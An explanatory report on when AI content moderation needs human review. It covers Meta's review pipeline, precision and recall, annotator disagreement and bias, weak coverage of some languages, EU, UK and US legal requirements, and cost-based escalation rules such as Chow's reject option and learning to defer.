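# Human review of ambiguous and sensitive content handled by AI: which cases need it, how well it works and what it costs

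## How AI screening and human review fit together

Organisations that handle large volumes of text, images or video often use AI to sort the material and have people judge part of it. Social media platforms enforce their rules this way, and translation services and archives use similar methods before they publish a translation or open a record. In human-in-the-loop review, a person decides certain items before or soon after an AI system's output takes effect. Other items receive an automatic decision, which software applies without a person looking at the item. Most of the published evidence concerns online content moderation, in which a platform checks its users' posts against its rules. Those findings do not always apply to archives and translation agencies, which usually handle far fewer items and can often hold each one back until somebody has read it.

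### The path of a single post

Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) quotes a politician who told Pakistan's National Assembly in May 2023 that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". A news channel posted a video of the speech on Facebook, which Meta owns. The video went through most stages of a large platform's review process, and Meta's accounts of its own system describe the remaining stages.

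Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that first predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. A separate system then uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. The prediction is usually a score, and the operator sets a threshold that determines whether software decides what happens to the item or escalates it. Escalation means sending an item from an automatic process to a person, or from one reviewer to a more expert one. Meta's automated systems flagged the parliament video 45 times as a possible breach of the rule against inciting violence.

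Software is good at recognizing exact copies of material that reviewers have already judged, but near-copies are harder. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health. A screenshot of it contains the same false claim but has a computer's menu bar along the top. A third image looks almost identical, but two changed words make its headline accurate. Software that matches images loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also delete the accurate version.

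Posts that software does not settle go into a queue, and a rule sets the order in which people review them. Meta (2024) ranks its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta's reviewers used to work mostly through user reports, and the company says they often spent too much time on posts that were mild or clearly within the rules.

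The first reviewer then opens the post. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) explains that posts needing context go to teams with the right language and subject knowledge. The company sometimes adds background, such as a note that a word historically used as a racial slur can also be used for self-empowerment. Two reviewers disagreed about whether the parliament video was a violation. Policy and subject-matter experts then found that it was not, so the video stayed up.

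If Meta had removed it, the channel would have received a notice and could have appealed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users reasons for a restriction and disclose any use of automated means. Users have six months to complain free of charge. Under the article on complaints, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which cannot rest on automated means alone. The act therefore requires human involvement in appeals but lets platforms automate the first decision. It is less clear how firmly the authorities enforce this. The parliamentary question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks the European Commission how it checks compliance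 with the rule.

Meta referred the parliament video to the Oversight Board, a semi-external panel of experts that reviews some of the company's decisions. In *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up. It read the call for hangings as figurative and applied an exception for posts that raise awareness.

In the last stage, reviewers mark which policy a post breaks, and those labels train the software that searches for similar posts, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). Reviewers' mistakes also enter the training data. The first two people to judge the parliament video gave it opposite labels, and a model would learn a different rule from each. Posts that nobody flags or reports get no labels unless someone samples them.

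### Language models as first readers

Language models that read a written policy now do much of the initial screening that older classifiers or people used to do. An older classifier infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when a rule changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A moderator can edit the policy and run the model again the same day.

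Large AI models seldom read everything, because they are slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over all the content and sends only what they flag to its reasoning model. Even so, this kind of checking has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division across the industry, with large models reserved for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment.

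A model that can read a moderation policy may still apply it badly. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which one family of models labelled too few messages abusive and another, which developers had tuned with human feedback, labelled too many. Those models, which include Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so newer ones may err in a different direction. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also consists of deliberation, appeals and interpreting what a community values, and that AI can only look backward. On that view, even if a model followed the written rules perfectly, people would still have to decide what a rule should mean in cases its writers had not foreseen.

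### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 3,000 break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts. Each day it flags 12,670 posts, of which 9,970 are permitted, and misses 300 violations.

| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 9,970 | 12,670 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 987,030 | 987,330 |
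| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items in a given set that break the rule, here 0.3%. Recall is the share of violations the classifier caught, here 2,700 of 3,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were violations, here 2,700 of 12,670, or 21%. If the service removed every flagged post automatically, it would delete 9,970 permitted posts a day and still miss 300 violations.

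Precision is low because few posts break the rule. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of innocent posts and correctly flags 90% of guilty ones, but innocent posts are so much more common that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than three to one. In a set where 30% of items break the rule, the same classifier's precision would be about 97%. A precision figure from one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The classifier is right on 98.97% of the posts, while a program that flagged nothing would be right on 99.7%.

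Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that at a higher threshold the classifier catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted posts. It then flags about 3,100 posts a day, and precision rises to 68%, but it misses 900 violations instead of 300. Many services use two thresholds, automatically removing posts that score above the higher one and sending those between the two to human reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats the choice of what to escalate as a balance between the harm of a wrong decision and the cost of a reviewer's time.

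Such rules depend on calibrated scores, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.8, about 800 of them break the rule. The 12,670 flagged posts should have an average score of about 0.21. An average of 0.9 would mean the classifier was badly overconfident, and a service that removed everything above 0.8 would delete many permitted posts without knowing it.

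Precision and recall also assume that somebody knows which posts truly break the rule. In practice that knowledge comes from reviewers, who differ. Annotator agreement measures how often independent reviewers give the same label, and its usual statistic, kappa, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each call 21% of the flagged posts violations would agree on about 67% of them even if they labelled at random, mostly because both would say "permitted" so often. If they agree on 90%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The correction matters most when violations are rare. Two people who each picked 3 posts in every 1,000 at random from the whole day's traffic would agree on 99.4% of all posts and have a kappa of zero.

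### Three ways to place a person

A service can put people at different points in this process. In the strictest arrangement, a person decides on each item the classifier flags before anything is removed. Reviewers in the example would make 12,670 decisions a day. Alternatively, the software removes posts automatically while a supervisor watches for a sudden jump in removals and can reverse a decision or halt the system. In the lightest arrangement, an audit, the software acts alone and people later check a sample of what it did.

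The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The first roughly corresponds to a person deciding each item, and the second to a person supervising the system. Human-in-command is broader than an audit because it includes the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. An audit happens only afterward. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) mentions 10% as a possible sampling rate. At that rate, an auditor would review 1,267 of the day's removals in the example and find about 997 wrongful deletions. Nearly 9,000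 other wrongful deletions would stand until the posts' owners appealed. A sample of removals would also miss all 300 violations that the AI let through, which is one reason the checklist calls for samples with different types of outcome.

A workflow may belong to the strictest arrangement on paper but work like the lightest in practice. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automatic. It cites a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS attributes this to automation bias, a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when the evidence does not support it. Frequent agreement alone cannot prove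 automation bias, since the tool may often have been right.

The EDPS checklist also treats a system that needs frequent human correction as unfit for use. The example classifier would fail that test if it removed posts itself, because almost four in five of its removals would be wrong. It works fairly well as a filter, cutting a million posts to 12,670 for people to read. Whether 21% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged post before a person sees it.

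### Four kinds of difficulty

Some posts are ambiguous even to a reader who has all the words. The parliament video is an example. Its call to hang 200 people is incitement if the speaker means it, but he counted himself among those to die, and Meta's reviewers disagreed about it. Adding reviewers may reveal such ambiguity without resolving it. Kath and colleagues cite a dataset of mostly implicitly toxic statements on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement.

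When context is missing, the information needed to judge a post exists outside it. Meta gives bullying as an example, because a close friend and a tormentor can use the same insult. A human reviewer who sees only the text has no more information about the relationship than the software has. More context helps, such as earlier messages in the conversation or an account from the person insulted.

Other material has a meaning that only readers who know the culture will recognise. The Oversight Board considered a video from Pakistan that identified a person accused of blasphemy. Under Meta's internal guidance, people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan are a group put at risk by exposure, so naming one breaks a rule that the same sentence might not break elsewhere. A system flagged the video because it was likely to go viral, and policy experts then recognised the danger. By the time they removed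 it, users had viewed it 48,000 times and shared it more than 14,000 times.

Local reviewers are the usual remedy, but the knowledge that qualifies them to judge a conflict can also lead others to doubt their neutrality. In *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong*, Turowski (2023) writes for Meta that it often takes a local to understand a word or a political climate. He was responding to accusations, which he denied, that the company's reviewers censored Ukrainian posts and spared Russian propaganda.

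Finally, some sensitive or distressing material clearly breaks the rules, such as a video of a killing posted to celebrate it. Meta lists obviously graphic or extreme content among the things its software detects well. Human review would add little accuracy, and automatic removal spares reviewers from watching the video. A person may still need to decide what happens next. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a plan to hand much more of the work to AI, but people would still inform law enforcement.

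## Deciding which content a person should judge

An organisation has to decide which kinds of content need human review before it sets thresholds or hires reviewers. Ambiguity alone is a poor guide. An ambiguous joke about a football club may harm no one. A threat may need a person to review it even if its meaning is obvious to every speaker of the language, because the software barely handles that language. Five questions about each category of content cover most of what matters in this decision.

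1. Do informed people disagree about the answer? To find out, have several people who know the policy label the same hundred or so items separately. If they often differ, an accuracy figure for the software means little, because it depends on whose labels the tester treated as correct.
2. Does the answer depend on context that the system lacks? Escalation helps only if the missing information reaches the reviewer.
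3. Would an error do grave or irreversible harm? Ask this separately about removing an item wrongly and leaving it up wrongly, since one may be far worse than the other.
4. Does the software cover the language or dialect poorly? Only a test on labelled examples in that language can answer this.
5. Does the law require a person? Such laws usually apply to one stage of the process, often the appeal.

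Where the law requires human review at a particular stage, that requirement decides the question for that stage. Otherwise, software can reasonably decide alone when informed people agree on the right decision, the item can be judged without outside context, and tests in the item's language show few errors. If any of these conditions fails, the amount of human review for that category of content should depend on how serious a mistake would be. The risk of a serious mistake justifies having a person review the decision before it takes effect. If wrongly allowing the content and wrongly restricting it would both do little harm, and users can easily appeal, an automatic decision may be acceptable even when people disagree about the content.

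### The test applied to five items

The table applies the test to five items on a social media platform. It leaves out the questions about language and law because their answers depend on where the platform operates and who uses it.

| Item | Do informed people disagree? | What context is missing? | What could an error do? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | Often, even within the group | Who is speaking, and to whom | Silence the people the rule protects, or leave abuse up | A person with the context decides before removal |
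| Satirical post | Sometimes | The account's usual output | Remove a joke until it is stale | A person checks before removal; software may leave it up |
| War photograph | Yes, about its value to the public | Source, place and date | Hide evidence, or expose a victim | A warning screen at once, then a specialist |
| Suicide note | Seldom about the urgency | Whether the writer is in danger now | Cost a life | Software raises the alarm, and a trained person responds |
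| Known abuse image | Almost never | Usually none | Spread the image, or penalise an innocent user | Software blocks it; people check a sample and any appeal |

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often as a sign of solidarity. Having someone from that group judge it does not ensure consistent decisions, because members of the same group can disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that works with more than two reviewers, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, which is close to chance. On whether to report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the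 group and 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider.

The researchers recruited a tiny sample through networks of people who work in AI, gave the annotators no training and do not claim that the results generalise. Even so, a single reviewer from the group looks like a weak safeguard. Annotators' decisions to report a post correlated with whether the slur was derogatory and whether the author aimed it at themselves. A service could ask its reviewers those two questions and show them the author's profile and the surrounding conversation.

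Satire often depends on information outside the post. Suppose an account publishes a mock press release in which a minister promises to jail all cyclists. On its own, the post is a false statement about a public figure. The account's name and earlier posts show that it is a joke, and software that receives them may judge many such cases correctly. A wrongly removed post can in principle be restored, but a joke about the day's news has little value after a week of appeals.

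Reviewers may agree on what a war photograph shows but disagree on whether the public should see it. They may also need to check whether it comes from the war in the caption. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression has called for human involvement in critical contexts such as armed conflict, according to a legal study by Vargas Penagos, *Platforms on the hook?* (2025). A warning screen limits distress while a specialist checks the source and, unlike deletion, keeps what could be evidence of a crime.

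A suicide note posted online needs a fast response more than fine judgement. Software should raise an alarm at a low threshold, because missing a real note could lead to a death, while a false alarm takes someone only a few minutes to check. Deleting the post automatically could prevent the writer's friends from responding. If the same words appeared in an archived letter from 1910, the concern would be the privacy of the writer's family, and nobody would need to decide within minutes.

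Software recognises a known abuse image by comparing its hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the file, with those in a database. People have already judged the original, so a matching copy needs no new judgement. The remaining errors come from wrong database entries and from matching that is loose enough to catch altered copies. Reviewers can find both kinds of error by checking a sample of matches instead of every image.

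### How identity and beliefs change the label

Some disagreement is normal when people judge abusive language. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that participants differed in some way on 85% of comments. That figure includes differences over whether they were comfortable seeing the comment on any platform, so it overstates how often they would disagree about removing it.

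Part of the variation comes from annotators' identities and beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in participants' average ratings. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59.

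More conservative participants also tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic, but they rated posts in African American English as more toxic. A review team whose members mostly share similar politics could therefore be lenient with some posts and strict with others. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Participants with more racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic. The link between support for unrestricted speech and milder ratings of these posts was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

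These participants gave their own impressions and had no written policy to apply. A policy might narrow their differences, but there is reason to doubt it would remove them. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, and research in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

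Raters who belong to the group a post targets also label it differently from outsiders, and the direction of the difference depends on the group. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected about 40,000 ratings from 828 people in the United States, covering 6,822 posts. Members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw in posts about Asian people, so no single correction to outsiders' ratings would fix both errors.

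Moderation software averaged only 63.6% accuracy when judged by the standard of the targeted groups. About 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored roughly 60%. The posts were machine-generated, and a language model wrote the surrounding conversations, so accuracy on real posts may differ.

Adding reviewers from the same pool averages out random differences but not a shared bias, so it matters to a designer which of the two is present. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes some groups whose members often disagreed with one another but whose errors cancelled out. Other groups were consistently biased in one direction. Atheists and young adults, for example, underestimated hate directed at people with hearing or visual impairments.

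A demographic quota does not solve the problem. *Who and What?* (2026) checked which characteristics of annotators predicted their toxicity ratings consistently across three splits of the data. The only two that did so on their own were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought it should come down. That result is partly circular, since a person who wants a post removed will probably also call it toxic, but it fits the low agreement that the study of reclaimed slurs found among people who share an identity. A varied team is more likely to include someone who notices what the others miss, but no member can speak for a whole community.

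### Languages that software handles badly

The best evidence on differences between languages comes from an audit of Twitter as it was shortly before its sale in late 2022. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day, across eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. They then ran several hate speech classifiers on the tweets and picked the best for each language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Results were particularly poor outside the European languages. Results for English were worse than for several other European languages, although developers have more English data.

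The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since replaced. It caught a large share of the hate, but its precision was very low because it wrongly flagged so many other tweets. The older classifiers often mistook swearing for hate and flagged tweets that quoted a hateful remark to discuss it. Native speakers also found it hard to separate hate from other content, and agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful.

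Poor software is a reason to use more human moderators, but platforms may not have enough who work in the language concerned. Researchers simulated a workflow in which software ranked tweets and moderators reviewed those at the top of the list, using the number of moderators Twitter had reported for each language. Users would have seen meaningfully less hate in English, French and German, but the researchers described Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese as "effectively unmoderated". A large reduction in hate would have required about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic, because of the volume of Arabic tweets and the weaker detection.

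That simulation describes what Twitter's staff could have achieved. In practice, only about a fifth of the hateful tweets were gone five months later, and the researchers found no relationship between removal and language.

Coverage can also vary within a language. Sap and colleagues point to earlier research in which software flagged harmless text in African American English. A service that tests its classifier on English without regard to dialect could miss this problem, so its test sample should include the dialects its users write in. When no reliable test exists for a language, the cautious choice is to use software only to rank items for review and leave removal decisions to people who speak the language.

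### Accuracy and legitimacy

An organisation might give a decision to a person for accuracy, because the person will be right more often. It might also do so for legitimacy, so that someone accountable considers the case, gives reasons and can change the outcome. If accuracy is the only aim, software should take over once fair tests show that it makes fewer errors. Legitimacy could justify keeping a person even then.

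*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues on grounds of legitimacy that language models should only assist people or supplement their deliberation, because models cannot take responsibility for what they produce and users should be able to contest moderation decisions. This argument is weaker where human reviewers can take little responsibility themselves, as is the case for many. A contractor who clicks "remove" rarely answers to the user, and the company remains liable whether a person or a program made the decision. Vargas Penagos reports a related argument by the legal scholars Griffin and Stallman that a platform need not add a person merely to have someone accountable, because the Digital Services Act already provides for liability and regulatory oversight.

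Language models can also give reasons for decisions. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise the evidence for a reviewer and draft an explanation based on the policy. A fluent explanation may not give the real basis for a decision, but the same is true of a form letter that a reviewer selects from a menu.

A reviewer can add the authority to act on an argument that nobody foresaw. If a user explains that a quoted threat came from a court transcript, a reviewer with enough authority can restore the post and tell the policy team that the rule needs an exception. A reviewer who can only choose between two preset options can do much less. The legitimacy argument is therefore most persuasive for appeals and severe penalties, such as closing an account, and has little force for the first removal of an obvious scam.

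### Cases with no correct answer

When informed people hold lasting and incompatible views about a piece of content, critics of human review can fairly question whether there is a right answer for a reviewer to find. The decision may depend on who is on shift, and software would at least be more consistent.

Gordon and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement is lasting. People sometimes label the same comment differently when they see it again. The researchers used the frequency of these reversals to estimate which labels were slips and which reflected a person's stable opinion. They then compared a classifier's decisions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of the usual single majority label.

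The main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. On a popular set of online comments, models had reportedly reached 0.95. After the correction, even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label could score only 0.73. Better software could not score higher, because any single decision about a contested comment will contradict somebody's settled view. The correction barely changed the results for recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree.

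The critics are largely right about accuracy. More information settles some disagreements but can create others. When Suvarna and colleagues added conversational context to posts, disagreement between the targeted group and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. Context may clarify a vague remark or give people more to disagree about.

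The service still has to act on a contested post, and it can decide better by using a panel instead of one reviewer, publishing the reasons and applying them to later cases. The Oversight Board did roughly this with the Pakistani parliament speech, when it explained why it read the call for hangings as figurative. This procedure gives users a rule they can dispute and makes the next decision depend less on who is on shift, though it doesn't uncover a correct answer. Escalating a contested post to a single anonymous reviewer achieves very little because it provides neither benefit. The service may also have a milder option than removal, such as a warning label, which makes a wrong decision less harmful from either point of view.

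Another approach is to decide openly whose judgement counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance half women and half men, and the model predicts its verdict. The juries composed by 18 moderators of online communities included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset implied, and 14% of the classifications changed. These jurors are statistical predictions of real people, so they cannot hear an appeal. But the experiment shows that using a majority vote is also a choice about whose opinion prevails, even if nobody made that choice deliberately.

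For the same reason, a service should keep each reviewer's label, not only the majority's answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which models trained to capture disagreement performed better and had better-calibrated confidence. The service can also use the individual labels to see which categories are contested, which is the first question of the test.

### When software should decide alone

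The case for automation is strongest where the content is clear and viewing it does harm, as with a known abuse image. Automatic removal spares reviewers from seeing the image, and the people depicted also have an interest in fewer strangers seeing it. Having people review such content by default would do harm and bring hardly any benefit.

Volume is another reason not to send every plain case to a person, because easy cases would take up the time of the people best able to judge hard ones. Vargas Penagos recalls that John Milton, attacking the licensing of books in 17th-century England, said censors would need to be learned and judicious but would find the work tedious. Platforms have the same difficulty with far more material.

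One way to choose which cases a model should decide is "conditional delegation", which Vargas Penagos attributes to Lai and colleagues. Before launch, people work with the model to find the kinds of case in which it is trustworthy, such as posts that contain a particular word. After launch, the model decides only those cases, and the rest go to a reviewer or another model. The method suits the five-question test well because it limits the model to tested categories instead of letting it decide everything that receives a high score.

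Some evidence weighs against automating more moderation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had fewer reviewers at work and relied more on software. Wrongful removals and appeals increased, according to a European Commission assessment that Vargas Penagos cites. He also describes research on Reddit's Automoderator, a simple rule-based tool that helps volunteers flag posts. It made moderation more efficient, but the volunteers had to correct its mistakes and answer complaints about them.

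Giving the subtler cases to large language models, as Kath and colleagues describe, could still reduce the number of posts that need a person, especially when the wording is hard to understand but informed readers would agree once they understood it. Hate speech calls for caution, because GPT-5.1 still flagged far too much in the Twitter audit. Newer models may do better, and a service can check this with the same labelled sample it used to measure disagreement. But a better model would not resolve a dispute over values or supply a missing fact about the speaker.

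### What the law requires

European law rarely requires a person to make the first decision about a post. The main duty, in Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, is to have "appropriately qualified" staff supervise decisions on complaints. The article does not explicitly require a person to decide every complaint afresh, and it does not define "appropriately qualified". According to Vargas Penagos, a platform could comply with anything from trained moderators to a court-like body such as the Oversight Board. Griffin and Stallman, whom he cites, think the article calls for systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff more than for a large number of reviewers.

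Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, appears stricter. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case (2023), which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can count as such a decision when it plays a determining role in the final decision. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

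Vargas Penagos argues that Article 22 of the GDPR applies to content moderation, because removing a post or closing an account affects the contract between a user and a platform. But the article allows exceptions when EU or national law authorises the automated decision and protects the person's rights. He thinks the Digital Services Act provides that authority, and that its complaints system is one of the safeguards. On this reading, the GDPR does not require a person to review each removal, though it sets tighter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or sexual orientation.

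Some kinds of content have rules of their own:

- The EU's regulation on terrorist content requires safeguards for technical measures against such material, in particular human oversight and verification. Vargas Penagos takes this to mean that a person must be involved when software flags a post as terrorist. The regulation does not oblige platforms to use automated tools, but it normally gives them one hour to remove material after an order from the authorities.
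- The Copyright Directive makes decisions to block or remove an upload subject to human review. The Court of Justice treats this as part of the user's right to complain, so a filter can still block the upload first.
- The European Media Freedom Act entitles news organisations to receive reasons before a very large platform restricts their content, and normally gives them 24 hours to reply. It does not expressly mention human review.

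The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but its list of those systems does not include content moderation.

In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. Under its first codes on illegal content, from December 2024, services should assess suspected illegal material and take it down swiftly. They may combine people and software, and the codes do not require a person to decide every item. A service may also depart from the codes if it meets its duties under the act in another way. The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover, according to Tonneau and colleagues.

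In the United States, whether anyone has looked at a file can affect a criminal case. *United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned four email attachments that Google's software had matched to known child abuse images. Google reported the files without any employee opening them, and an investigator then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this was an unlawful search because the investigator saw more than Google had. Other federal appeals courts have taken the opposite view of similar searches. Where *Wilson* applies, a company can still report a matched image without having its staff look at it, but the police will then generally need a warrant to open it.

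## Choosing which items to escalate

The five-question test sorts content into categories. In a category handled by both software and people, a service still has to choose which posts to send to a person, because it can seldom afford to have someone read them all. The choice depends on each post's expected harm if the automatic decision stands and the expected cost of asking a person.

### When a review pays for itself

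Let p be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, E the cost of an error, R the cost of a review and q the chance that the reviewer gets the item wrong. If software decides alone, the expected cost is p × E. If a person decides, the service pays for the review and also bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, so the expected cost is R + q × E. Escalation is cheaper when

p × E > R + q × E

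Dividing both sides by E gives the rule:

p > R ÷ E + q

Suppose a review costs $0.20, an error costs $5 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. The threshold for escalation is 14%, which is the review cost divided by the error cost (4%) plus the reviewers' error rate (10%). If the automatic decision on a post has a 30% chance of being wrong, the average cost is $1.50 if software decides and $0.70 if a person does, so the post should go to a person. If the chance is 5%, software should decide, because the average cost is $0.25 with software and still $0.70 with a person.

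Most of the 14% threshold comes from the reviewer's error rate. Halving the price of a review would lower the threshold to 12%, while halving the reviewer's error rate would lower it to 9%. Even if an error cost $5,000, the threshold would stay just above 10%, because a reviewer who is wrong more often than the software adds errors however much is at stake. High stakes therefore call for a better reviewer or a panel. On heavily contested posts, a reviewer might be wrong 46% of the time, which raises the threshold to 50%. If there are only two options, software that is more likely wrong than right could choose the other one, so a review of these posts would never improve accuracy enough to justify its cost.

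Under the rule, the example service should send the posts its classifier flags to reviewers and leave the rest to the classifier. The classifier flags 12,670 of a million daily posts, and 2,700 of those break the service's rules. Leaving all the flagged posts up would cost $13,500 a day in errors, and removing them all would cost $49,850. Reviewing them would cost $8,869, made up of $2,534 in fees and $6,335 in reviewers' errors. For the 987,330 posts that are not flagged, the automatic decision is wrong only 0.03% of the time. Reviewers who erred on 10% of these posts would make almost 99,000 mistakes while looking for 300 violations. They would surely make fewer errors on plainly harmless posts, so q should be the error rate for the kind of item in question.

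### Chow's reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed machines that can decline to classify an item, an approach now called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out his rule for a yes-or-no decision. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and decline in between. In the worked example, c is 0.14, counting both the reviewer's fee and the reviewer's mistakes. Software then removes posts that are more than 86% likely to break the content rule, leaves up those below 14% and sends the rest to people.

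A post's treatment depends only on which side of each threshold its probability falls. A post with an 88% chance of breaking the rule is treated the same as one with a 96% chance, so the probabilities have to be accurate near the thresholds of 14% and 86% but can be rough elsewhere.

Chow also worked out how errors fall as a machine declines to decide more often, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that the gains diminish. Suppose a service first reviews the posts its AI is most likely to have misjudged, and its reviewers make no mistakes. If the next 100 posts each have a 40% chance of error, reviewing them prevents about 40 errors. Once the chance falls to 14%, another 100 reviews prevent only about 14. Doubling the review team should therefore bring much less than double the benefit.

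The rule's weakness is that it assumes the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were badly off. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A moderation service can do the same by using separate labelled samples to set its thresholds for removing content and for leaving it up.

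### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every item the machine declines, but a reviewer may be excellent at judging threats in English and poor at judging sarcasm in Arabic. Learning-to-defer methods estimate how well the reviewer would do on each item. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if reviews are free and the aim is to minimize errors, an item should go to the reviewer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. Adding a charge for each review gives the cost rule above, with a different q for each item.

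Suppose the software has a 20% chance of error on each of two posts. The reviewer errs on 5% of posts like the first, which puts the threshold for escalating it at 9%, so it should go to the reviewer. The second post is in a dialect the reviewer barely knows, and the reviewer errs on 30% of such posts. That puts its threshold at 34%, so the software should decide unless the service can find a better reviewer.

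These methods train two functions, one that classifies the item and one that assigns the decision to either the classifier or a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag give a simple example of why it helps to train them together. A population has two groups, and the expert judges everyone in the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained on its own has to fit both groups and does badly on each. Training the functions together allows the expert to handle the larger group and the classifier to focus on the smaller one. Similarly, a moderation classifier wouldn't need to handle satire well if satire always went to people.

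The mathematical guarantees are limited. Minimising the combined errors of model and expert directly is too hard for a computer, so developers minimise a substitute formula. Mozannar and Sontag prove that theirs is consistent, meaning that it leads to the best policy if the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, for models of limited flexibility, several of these formulas do not guarantee that training will find an error-free combination of model and expert, even when one exists.

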